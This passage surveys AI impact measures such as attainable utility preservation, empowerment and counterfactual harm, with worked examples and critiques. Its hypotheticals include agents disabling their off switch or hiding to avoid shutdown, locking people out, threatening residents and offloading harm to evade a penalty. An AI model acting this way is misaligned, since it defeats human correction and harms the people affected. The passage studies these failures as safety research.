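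Dividing by Scale keeps the penalty the same if the designers multiply all the auxiliary scores by 1,000, but not if they multiply only one of them. Turner and colleagues allow the designers to instead divide by the penalty for some mild action, such as making one paper clip, an example Turner used elsewhere.

Scale also makes it easier to see how much impact a given λ permits. In some of the test environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal and earns 1 point. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the penalty equals Scale and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is more than 1, the agent never finishes.

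The robot in the two-vase room now has three auxiliary goals: keeping vase 1 whole, being at the far side, and entering the next room. Each is worth 1 if the robot can achieve it and 0 if it can't, however long it takes. The door to the next room will lock unless the robot props it open now. If the robot does nothing, it can achieve the first two goals but not the third, so Scale is 2.

| Action | Vase 1 whole | At far side | Next room entered | Penalty / Scale, losses only | Penalty / Scale, AUP |
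|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prop the door open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Break vase 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Do both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Propping the door also scores 0 on relative reachability if the robot can remove the prop later, because it can still reach every state it could have reached before. AUP gives propping the door the same score as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues, who describe AUP as a generalisation of their own measure, divide by the number of goals instead of by Scale, but this would still give both actions the same score, 1/3.

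### Why AUP counts gains

AUP penalises an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues accept that nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct goal, but they count gains because people also have to be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent predicts that somebody will switch it off if it does nothing. It can't achieve anything once it is off, so hiding somewhere in the factory would greatly increase its score on every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would ignore this increase, but AUP penalises it heavily. AUP also discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody wanted it to, because it would lose abilities.

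Turner's wider argument relies on instrumental convergence. A dangerous agent would usually start by gaining money, computing power or a loyal army, which would also help with most of the auxiliary goals. In his first write-up of the method, he proved that any action that changes how well an agent could achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve some other goal. But the proof covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, and it doesn't establish how large the other change is. An agent with three or even thirty auxiliary goals might gain a lot of power without changing how well it could achieve any of them.

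Counting gains also has a drawback. If a cleaning robot's battery is nearly flat, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to achieve anything, so plugging itself in counts as a large impact. The formula can't distinguish this from hiding from the person with the off switch, because both keep the robot running when it would otherwise have stopped.

A designer could instead handle shutdown separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five utility functions in order of priority. Obeying commands and keeping the off switch usable are near the top, a term for caution and reversibility based on auxiliary goals comes lower down, and the ordinary task comes last. The off switch then no longer depends on a penalty for gaining abilities. But if the agent follows the order strictly, no amount of success at the task can make up for the slightest loss of reversibility,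 so a cooking robot could never break an egg. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues uses the opposite order, putting the task first and then minimizing side effects within an allowed loss of performance.

### Options that the agent could take up later

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for a single step. If the agent could still take up an option one step later, the penalty for taking it up now reflects only the one-step delay.

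Suppose the door locks after two steps instead of immediately, and entering the next room is worth 1 point, reduced by a tenth for every step of delay. If the robot props the door now, it can enter one step later, which is worth 0.9. If it does nothing now, it can prop the door on the next step and enter on the one after, which is worth 0.81. The penalty for propping the door now, before scaling, is the difference, 0.09. If the robot waits until the last moment, doing nothing would mean losing access to the room, so the penalty for propping the door is 0.9. By acting one step earlier, the robot keeps the same option for a tenth of the penalty.

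This matters more when the option is staying switched on. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. They calculate that disabling the switch on the first step incurs a penalty of 1, because the agent could still have disabled it on the second. If they had compared disabling the switch with being switched off, the penalty would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ they used in their experiments. A version of AUP that simulates several steps of doing nothing after each action can account for this difference, because the simulated agent is switched off if it hasn't disabled the switch.

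### Why some events matter to people

Turner's first proposal treated impact as a change in which objects exist, such as a vase turning into shards. In *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts on LessWrong, he argued that he and most other researchers had started in the wrong place. He began instead by asking why people think some events are a big deal, and answered that events matter to us because they change how well we can get what we want.

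In one thought experiment, robots on another planet care only about collecting pebbles, and one day all their pebbles turn into worthless blocks of obsidian. This is a catastrophe for the robots but hardly matters to anyone here. Learning that people were being tortured on some distant planet would horrify us but wouldn't matter to the robots. An asteroid hitting the Earth would be terrible for anyone living here, including a visiting robot, because a destroyed robot can't collect pebbles. Turner calls impact that depends on what someone values "value impact", and impact that affects agents with almost any goal "objective impact". AUP is meant to limit objective impact, which is why it doesn't need the correct goal.

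He also argued against measuring impact as a difference between states. Some of his examples, such as scrambling stars that nobody could ever reach, make the same point as the lost car key and the gale in the park. He added that a $20,000 bonus feels equally important to the person receiving it whether or not they know the world is made of atoms, so the feeling probably doesn't come from comparing physical descriptions.

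One reader struggled to see how the thesis was more than a tautology. Turner agreed that it was tautological, but answered that almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to mention that people want an AI system to leave them able to get what they want. This is a fair defence of the posts, but the concession limits what they establish. If "what we want" includes everything anyone cares about, no event could be a counterexample. Researchers can use the thesis to decide where to look for a measure, but they can't use it to show that any particular formula is right.

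The series seems to have helped some people think. One reader, who nominated it for an annual review, wrote that it had made them much more precise about impact, and another called it a concrete example of deconfusion. These readers liked the posts and were reporting that they felt less confused, so their comments are only weak evidence that measuring impact makes safety clearer.

Turner made a stronger claim about assurance, writing that an impact measure would be the first safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective "without assuming anything about the objective". He compared it with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring plans instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer needs a supply of plans that somebody knows to be mostly safe. He also thought that a safeguard shouldn't depend on the AI system having learned human values, because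 people need the safeguard most if that learning fails. The comparison assumes that researchers can find a good impact measure, and the existing ones have the faults described above.

### The agent's abilities and ours

Turner's thesis is about what people can achieve, but he deliberately made the AUP formula depend only on what the agent can achieve. As he explained in the discussion under *Human values are complicated and fragile*, this lets designers consider how the agent's own abilities change "without locating a human in the environment". They don't have to tell the agent what a human is or what humans want.

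Turner conjectured that the best plans for a badly chosen goal tend to be catastrophic because they involve seeking power, so he expected the substitution to work. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* derives this conjecture from two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they still control the future. The second is that an agent would realistically take control from them only to gain power for its own goal. Turner was fairly sure of the second claim, except for "evil" agents that want to hurt people. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power also has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.

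Smaller harms can go almost unpenalized when they happen far from the agent. Suppose a robot in London sends a signal that makes a machine in New Zealand smash a vase. The robot could hardly have used that vase for any goal. If γ is 0.996, as in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, a goal worth 1 point that needs a whole vase ten steps away has an attainable value of about 0.96. If the vase is 5,000 steps away, the value is about 0.000000002. The penalty for breaking the distant vase is therefore almost zero, although its owner loses as much as the owner of a nearby vase would.

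The penalty can also be too large. If a robot rides a lift to a basement and can't get out again, it loses nearly all its abilities and incurs a large penalty, even if nobody needed it upstairs.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* criticises both AUP and the future-tasks reward for protecting only the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-tasks reward depends on the agent's ability to complete those tasks, and proposes rewarding the agent for what others in its environment can later achieve. This would protect the vase in New Zealand, but it requires the robot to know something about the vase's owner, which Turner was trying to avoid.

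### Empowerment

An older measure of ability involves no goals at all. Empowerment, which researchers in artificial life introduced in 2005, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what happens next:

max_p(a) I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits someone could learn about A by looking at S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Empowerment* (2013) defines S′ as the later state of the agent's own sensors, so influence counts only if the agent can sense it. If the robot's camera can't see the windowsill, the second vase adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

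If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can choose between. Given enough time and a good camera, the robot in the two-vase room has 3 bits of empowerment with both vases whole, 2 bits with one broken and 1 bit with both broken. Each broken vase lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, so breaking the hundredth vase in a larger room would lower it as much as breaking the first, whereas relative reachability can't weight the vases equally.

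Researchers have usually made agents maximise empowerment, which leads the agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues considered having an agent minimise it instead, to keep the agent away from positions where it could easily cause harm. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

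But they found that minimising empowerment goes wrong in several ways. If an agent has a button that cuts off power to a million houses, the choice of whether to press it counts as only one bit of empowerment. If somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum, because all its actions can be recovered from the notes, even if it has had no other effect. The agent also has a reason to destroy things. In the two-vase room, breaking both vases lowers the robot's empowerment from 3 bits to 1, since it can no longer choose to break them.

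Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designers encode the actions. Suppose the agent can press the power button with any of sixteen fingers, and each finger leaves a different print. The agent now has sixteen distinguishable ways to press the button and one way to leave it alone, so its empowerment is about 4.1 bits, although pressing the button does no more harm to the million houses than before.

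A penalty on falls in empowerment would protect the vases, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would miss substitutions. Suppose the robot breaks vase 1 and replaces it with a lamp it can switch on and off. The robot still has 3 bits of empowerment, so the penalty is zero. Relative reachability would count the loss, because it compares each state separately and the robot can no longer reach any state in which vase 1 is whole.

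Turner prefers to define power as being in a position from which it is easier to achieve goals in general. He has speculated that AUP works because an agent that gains power becomes better at achieving nearly any goal. If so, it hardly matters which auxiliary goals the designers choose, and a single one, such as staying switched on, might even be enough.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many different goals, but concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For instance, a boat and a mountain bike each give access to places that the other doesn't, so which gives a traveller more power depends on how many of the goals under consideration involve reaching islands. An impact measure based on power has the same difficulty, and its designers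 resolve it, perhaps without noticing, when they choose the auxiliary goals.

We can also measure the empowerment of people instead of the agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help one person and treats a fall in a bystander's empowerment as a loss of agency. This avoids much of the error of using the agent's abilities as a proxy for ours, and it doesn't require a list of what the bystander wants. But the problem with the power button remains, because if an assistant cuts the wire to a bystander's switch, the bystander loses one bit whether the switch controls a reading lamp or a ventilator.

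### What Turner has since changed

In his first write-up, Turner presented AUP as a closed-form solution to low impact and claimed that it seemed to take major steps towards neutralising an agent's drives to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. He was much more cautious in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He reported that AUP had produced conservative behaviour in grid worlds and in more complex simulated environments, but did not claim to have an approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

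Turner had also begun to doubt the terms in which he had stated the theory. Attainable utility is the best achievable score on some objective, so a person's attainable utility is well defined only if their goals amount to an objective. He told AXRP in 2021 that human goals are not necessarily well described this way. One can always invent an objective that assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other, and say that humanity maximises it, but he considered this trivial. The idea that events matter because they change what we can do may still hold, but it becomes harder to turn into a formula.

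His most serious retraction concerns reward. The first write-up treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He has since added a warning to it, and he now calls this view a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. He now thinks reward is closer to a setting that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the system during training. It strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and these need not include any desire for reward. If he is right, R_AUP can still define a measure of impact, but a system trained with R_AUP may learn habits that happened to keep the penalty low during training, without having any goal of keeping its impact low afterwards.

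## Whether impact can be defined without human values

Turner hoped that designers could write down a value-free measure of impact, meaning one that doesn't require first telling the agent what people want. A value-laden measure cannot be defined without saying what is good or bad for someone. Step 3 of the argument for measuring impact requires a value-free measure that can be used to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

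Strictly speaking, impact cannot be defined without human values. If two towns have identical statues in identical squares, and one town loves its statue while the other has voted to get rid of its own, a robot that removes both harms only the first town. A rule that considers only the statues, the squares and the robot's abilities gives both removals the same score. The towns do differ physically, since people's wishes are in their brains and in the council's minutes, but a rule that uses this difference to decide how much a missing statue counts is using what people value.

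A weaker version of the question is still open. A value-free measure might give a high number to every seriously harmful change, and to some harmless ones, while still leaving the agent enough to do. A smoke alarm is useful in a similar way, because it rarely misses a house fire even though it also goes off for burnt toast.

### Effects that the task was meant to have

An impact measure that can't distinguish harms from other effects can't distinguish a task's intended benefits either. Taylor and colleagues show this with a system that has to build a house for its operator while keeping its impact low. They consider the earth mover's distance, which treats each probability distribution as a pile of earth and calculates how much earth someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. Living in the new house would affect the operator's career and the local economy, which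 would increase the distance. The system might therefore get a lower impact score by building the house and keeping the operator out.

Suppose building the house adds 10 to R, years of living in it add 30, and changing the locks adds 1, so R is 40 if the operator moves in and 11 if the system locks the operator out. The task was only to build the house, so u is the same in both cases. If the penalty weight is low enough for the system to build the house at all, the system will also lock the operator out.

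Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system told to paint all cars pink. People will notice, which changes what happens in millions of brains, and the system could reduce this effect by interfering with their eyesight. Whoever gave the order didn't ask for people to notice, but wouldn't want the system to prevent it.

Taylor and colleagues suggest using causal counterfactuals to fix this. The measure would exempt follow-on effects, which result from achieving the goal. The operator can live in the house because it exists, so this effect would not count. Stripping the neighbours' houses for materials is a step towards the goal, so it would still count. They admit that the exemption doesn't exactly match what the operator would accept. If the house later collapses because of a bad design, that is a follow-on effect nobody wanted. Spending money on materials is not a follow-on effect, but the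 operator accepts it. They would have the system ask the operator about such cases.

Self-replicating paint is a harder test. Suppose the system sprays the cars with a pink paint that copies itself and spreads to the roads, the fields and the people. If the causal graph has a single variable for "the cars are covered in this paint" and treats it as the goal, the spread is a follow-on effect and adds nothing to the measured impact. If the graph has separate variables for the color and the chemistry, the spread follows from the chemistry, so it counts. The repair works only if someone has divided up the variables correctly.

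A more detailed causal graph would not help with the pink ambulances. Other drivers don't recognise them and don't move aside, so some patients die on the way to hospital. The repair exempts these deaths because they result from the ambulances being pink, which is the goal. As with the power plant's pollution, a causal graph doesn't show that people mind the deaths.

### Value-free, safe and useful at once

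Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an impact measure can be independent of human values, rule out catastrophes and let the agent do useful work. Any two of these are easy to achieve together. A huge penalty on every change rules out catastrophes without reference to human values, but it also stops the agent from doing anything. Making the penalty tiny lets the agent work but doesn't prevent catastrophes. Designers who fully understood human values could make an agent both safe and useful, but their measure would depend on those values.

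Having all three is logically possible, though. Suppose the agent may carry out only plans for which R is at most some limit L. This is safe if every catastrophic plan has an R above L, and useful if at least one worthwhile plan does not. Such an L exists whenever some worthwhile plan has a lower R than every catastrophic plan. This is easy to believe if the worthwhile plan is washing the dishes, but much harder if it is ending a disease or rebuilding a country's energy supply, because those plans, like a catastrophe, would change millions of lives. Shah's doubt is therefore strongest for the ambitious tasks for which people want very capable agents.

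Lindner and colleagues argue that every current deviation measure still needs some notion of value. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can choose between several reactions with different waste products. The penalty is the mass of waste released, compared with leaving the plant off. Suppose two reactions each earn 100 points for production, but one releases 10 kilograms of poisonous gas and the other releases 50 kilograms of oxygen:

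| Choice | u | R | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction with poisonous gas | 100 | 10 | 90 | −20 |
| Reaction with oxygen | 100 | 50 | 50 | −500 |
| Leave the plant off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system releases the poison at any weight below 10 and shuts the plant down at any weight above 10, so it never chooses the oxygen. Lindner and colleagues add that the penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

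This example shows that mass is a bad measure, which few people would dispute. It is less clear that it defeats measures based on what an agent can achieve. These have a common form:

d(s; s′) = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Here x ranges over goals, V_x(s) is how well the agent could do at goal x from state s, w_x is how much each goal matters, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Relative reachability and AUP are both versions of this. AUP might penalise the poison if one of its auxiliary goals required clean air, but a system that runs a plant doesn't need clean air itself, so the designers would have to include that goal on purpose. Lindner and colleagues agree that designers can express their values through the goals and weights, but the designers then have to specify what they care about, which was the original problem.

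Using equal weights does not avoid this choice. A critic asked Turner to imagine a vehicle that can't avoid running over one person, some pigeons or some cats. If the measure has one goal for each creature's survival and weights these goals equally, running over two pigeons has twice the impact of running over the person.

Turner replied by separating two purposes. The first is to stop a very capable agent from seeking power catastrophically, and he thinks a clean solution to this would not need information about what people value. The second is to prevent unwanted side effects in general, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thinks designers could make a lot of progress on this without such information, but would need it for a complete solution. He worked on the first because he considered the second hopeless without that information, at least for a superhuman agent.

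This gives up step 3 for ordinary harms and keeps it for catastrophes. The result depends on Turner's conjecture that catastrophes come from agents seeking power, and the critic had doubts about this too. The critic thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when several parties with different goals interact, so a good theory has to represent the other parties and what they can do. Turner thought it would probably be enough to keep the agent itself from gaining much power.

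Turner also once gave a reason to avoid all value-laden measures. If a measure correctly determined how good or bad every change was, designers could reverse its sign and have the agent maximise the result. The agent would then have the right goal and need no penalty. This argument works against a complete value-laden measure but not against a partial one. A designer who knows that deaths are bad, but not how to rank music against sport, can't give an agent the right goal but could still use that knowledge to improve a penalty.

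### Whether people agree more on size than on worth

Naiff and Goel conclude from Armstrong's case of the shifted orbits that a measure of impact has to include what matters to people. But they think partial knowledge of human values may be enough, and they expect people's judgements of impact to be easier to learn than their values as a whole. One reason is that the measure has to be accurate only for small impacts, because an action's exact score hardly matters once its impact is clearly far too large. Overestimating impact is also fairly safe, since it only makes the agent do less than it could.

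They also point out that a measure can use stand-ins for the things people value. Most people don't care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would change many things they do care about. A measure could therefore include the moon without anyone deciding what it is worth.

Naiff and Goel's most interesting reason is that people may agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland a large event but disagreed completely about its value. They give no data on how people rate ordinary actions, and the invasion is an easy case because it affects almost everything anyone could care about.

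Where people do disagree about size, Naiff and Goel suggest using the largest rating that anyone gives:

d(A, B) = max(d_A, d_B)

Here d_A and d_B are the ratings of two people, A and B. With two sensible raters this is a reasonable way to be cautious, but it becomes less practical as the group grows. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmless action a very high rating, independently of everyone else. With 1,000 raters, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. With 10,000 raters it is over 99.99%, so the agent can hardly do anything.

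Ignoring the highest ratings would also be a mistake. Suppose a robot might remove a wheelchair ramp from a library. Of 100 residents, 98 rate the impact as trivial, and the two who use wheelchairs rate it as enormous. Using the maximum rating instead of the median would protect those two people. Now suppose the robot might print a novel that two other residents consider blasphemous. The ratings are the same, with 98 low and two very high, so any rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the ramp and the novel alike. To keep the ramp and print the novel, somebody has to decide which objections should count.

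Naiff and Goel observe in a footnote that someone who loses their faith may stop regarding private blasphemy as a high-impact act. The act has not changed physically, so this person's judgment of its impact must have depended on their values. People may agree about how large an invasion's impact is because they agree that lives, homes and governments matter, even if they disagree about whose side to take.

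One proposal is to learn the concept of impact from human ratings, for example by training a separate classifier to recognise high-impact behaviour, although a model may learn to exploit the classifier's errors. Another is to judge actions on impact and value together. Restraining someone who might commit a crime has a large impact and doubtful value, so the agent should not do it. The agent could still take a high-impact action if its value were clear enough, but it would need to estimate value as well as impact.

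### Harm as a loss to someone

Other researchers start from value and define harm directly. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a common philosophical account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Its main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

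Doctors would prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. For the average patient, the expected harm of an action a is

h(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

U(a) is how well off the patient is after the action, and U(ā) is how well off the same patient would have been after some default action ā, which here is no treatment. The expected benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not, the figures are:

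| Treatment | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Recovery rate minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals their gain over the untreated recovery rate of 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds, so an agent that maximises only expected utility ranks the two treatments equally. They therefore have the agent maximise U − λh, where h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. This has the same form as an impact penalty, with harm in place of R. The last column of the table uses λ = 1.

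Harm aversion is different from caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could cancel the investment and give her back the $80. This removes all risk, but the expected harm is about $51, because in many cases the investment would have returned more than $80. A trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens has an expected harm of zero.

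This definition handles several cases that value-free measures get wrong. It counts releasing poison as harmful but not releasing oxygen. It treats letting the operator live in the house as a benefit, so the system has no reason to lock the door. A robot that moved the Earth by a metre would be harmless if nobody was worse off.

The definition of harm requires a utility function for the person affected, a causal model and a default action. Choosing the default action raises the baseline problem again. A hospital robot that fails to deliver insulin harms the patient if the default is standard care, but not if the default is doing nothing. The simple formula also gives zero harm when a robot breaks a vase that a backup robot would otherwise have broken. Richens and colleagues provide a more complicated version for such cases, after finding that the standard counterexamples in the philosophy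 of harm match those in the study of causation. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also developed a causal definition of harm in 2022.

The causal model is the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial of either treatment would show that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment. These figures are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, so telling the two treatments apart requires knowing how they work. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects that policies based on comparing the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment would commit everyone to claims that nobody can confirm or refute.

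The same paper points out that penalising harm will generally lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment has a recovery rate of 0.85 and an expected harm of 0.1. With λ = 1 it scores 0.75, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred die than would with the third treatment. A supporter can reply that a death caused by a doctor is worse than a death from disease. This is a moral position, and the value of λ determines how many extra deaths that position justifies.

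Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimizing harm can lead a doctor round in a circle. They invent figures for three ways of treating tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- Without treatment, one sixth of patients get outcome 1 and five sixths get outcome 4.
- With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5.
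- With weak antibiotics, five sixths get outcome 3 and one sixth get outcome 6.

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who starts with no treatment and makes each change that helps at least as many patients as it harms will end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of the patients do better with no treatment.

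However, this definition counts the patients who are worse off but ignores how much worse off they are, as Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge. Richens and colleagues weight each case by the utility lost, and an agent using their formula would not cycle through the treatments. With the current treatment as the default, it switches only if the gain in expected utility is greater than λ times the expected harm. Each switch therefore raises expected utility, so a series of switches can never return to the first treatment. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, and a harm-averse agent would keep whichever one it already had.

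### Catastrophe as the loss of what people have built

If value-free measures are more promising for catastrophes than for ordinary harms, it helps to know what a catastrophe is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares an agent's expected performance V with two other values. The baseline value V_∅ is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V_⊥ is what they get from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, this is the course of events with the shortest description as a computer program. For any η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

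V ≤ ηV_⊥ + (1 − η)V_∅

A robot that breaks a vase lowers V slightly below the baseline, so it is catastrophic only for a tiny η. An agent that wipes out all the benefits of human activity lowers V to the orthogonal value, where η is 1. An agent that deliberately pursued the opposite of what people wanted could perform even worse, but the definition is meant for agents that do damage while pursuing something else.

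The paper illustrates this with the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks. Someone has spent a long time building a city and now wants an AI agent to help. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with air. A program that produced the city would have to describe its buildings and parks, so it would be much longer. The simplest courses of events therefore leave no city. They are also very unlikely to produce the city its designer would hate most, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider.

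In a smaller example, people gradually move towards a good square on a grid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good position people have already reached, and 3.7 comes from the progress they would go on to make. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would get 4.1, which is catastrophic to a degree of about 0.47. The same agent would score perfectly on a measure that used the starting state as its baseline, because it would have undone nothing.

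This definition is value-laden, because calculating V requires the designer's true reward function. But it partly supports Turner's separation of the two purposes. Two players who want different cities would both lose nearly everything if an agent replaced the world with random blocks, so an observer could recognise this catastrophe without knowing which city either player preferred. If the agent only swapped a park for a tower, the observer would have to ask the players how much the change mattered to them.

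One weakness is that V is an average. Suppose that in another environment the baseline value is 10 and the orthogonal value is 0, and an agent has a 90% chance of achieving a value of 12 and a 10% chance of reducing the value to 0. Its expected performance is 10.8, which is above the baseline, so by this definition it is not catastrophic to any degree. Yet most people would hesitate to deploy an agent with a 10% chance of destroying everything they had built.

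### How much an objective has to contain

In earlier work, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much designers must communicate about their preferences to prevent a catastrophe. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes r̂, an imperfect substitute for the true reward function r*. Both functions score only the outcome, not how the agent achieved it. The amount of information that r̂ contains about r* is I(r*; r̂), in bits. If the agent's expected performance is at least the safety threshold V†, then under certain assumptions

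I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V̄ is the average true reward when the agent maximizes a function that contains no information about people's preferences, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables with these probabilities, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages.

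The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable. Naming one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't attain it, so they need a long list of alternatives. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designers want at least an even chance of a safe outcome. Ignoring σ̄, D is about 4 bits and 1/p is a million, so the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte.

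Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they guess that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the list could contain millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe objective is impossibly long therefore depends on these guesses as well as the theorem.

The result also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An agent in this model could learn that breaking a blue vase is bad and still not know whether breaking a green one is bad. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same value, but they argue that grouping would hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they are not, grouping helps a great deal. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with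 an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6.

If designers write a penalty R without using any information about r*, subtracting R from r̂ adds no information about r*, so it cannot fix an objective that contains too few bits about r*. Under the theorem's assumptions, no value-free penalty on outcomes can make such an objective safe for an agent this capable.

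A penalty on the agent's choice of policy can do better. Marklund and colleagues also study an agent that is penalized for departing from a random choice among policies that use no information about the environment or the designer's actual preferences. An untrained robot, for example, would probably just fall over. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about r* can produce an agent that performs better than these policies, if the penalty is set correctly. This partly answers Shah, because the penalty needs hardly any knowledge of values and the agent is safe on average and slightly useful. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement or provide a way to find the right penalty setting.

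The lower bound also doesn't apply to many impact measures because of their baselines. The theorem assumes that, once r* is fixed, the objective doesn't depend on the agent's actual environment. But a measure that compares the world with how it would be if the agent did nothing depends on that environment, which already partly reflects what people wanted, as Amodei and colleagues noted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes a similar point about oxygen, which people need because they evolved on a planet that has it. A measure defined without reference to human values can therefore still protect some of what people value.

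How much an impact measure protects people depends on how well they have already arranged the world. For example, a robot clearing a street after an earthquake starts from a baseline of rubble, broken pipes and blocked doors. A measure that counts every departure from this baseline penalises the robot both for removing a slab from someone's front door and for dropping one there.

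## How an agent could score low and still change a great deal

A robot clearing that street would work among residents who are also moving slabs, partly in response to what the robot does. An impact measure has to either count the residents' effects as the robot's or leave them out. Turner found that either choice gives the robot a bad incentive, and he described this dilemma in *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* before he developed attainable utility preservation (AUP).

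### What other people do

Suppose a robot slides a vase along a shelf to make room for a box. A resident who previously couldn't reach the vase picks it up and breaks it. The vase would be whole if the robot had stood still, so under the never-acted baseline the breakage counts as part of the robot's impact. The robot can lower its score by keeping residents away from everything it has moved. Turner calls an agent that interferes in this way clingy.

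He tried to subtract people's own choices. In simplified notation, one version penalises

effects(H, π) − effects(H, ∅)

Here π is the robot's plan, ∅ is doing nothing, and H is whatever people would do after watching the robot follow π. People behave the same way in both simulations, so their reactions should cancel out. This works as long as the robot doesn't change what people can do. It fails for the vase because the resident can't reach it in the second simulation, so the robot gets the blame again. Turner then compared the robot's plan one step at a time, and believed this version left out the effects of people's choices.

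If an impact measure doesn't penalize a robot for what people do, the robot can get people to do its work. It could threaten a resident until she breaks a vase. Turner knew of no value-free way to distinguish this from a case where the robot does something harmless and someone then decides to break a vase, since in both cases the robot acts and a person breaks a vase.

One commenter doubted the first half of the dilemma, because holding people still is a large effect. A penalty for people's reactions might therefore encourage the robot to influence them as little as possible. This is a good reason to think the robot wouldn't hold a whole town still, but locking one resident out of one room could still incur a smaller penalty than breaking a vase.

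Turner guessed that a solution might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. It considers every order in which the participants could join and averages how much each one adds. Neither the robot nor the resident would have broken the vase alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole breakage, and each is assigned half of it. This seems fair if the resident acted freely, but the split is the same if the robot threatened her. The rule for attributing effects fails here, and Turner became more pessimistic about finding a short rule that avoids judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

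### What a helper can do

Turner expected AUP to avoid the dilemma because it measures changes in the agent's own abilities. He thought building a powerful successor would count as about as much impact as the agent becoming powerful itself. Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that the two need not count equally.

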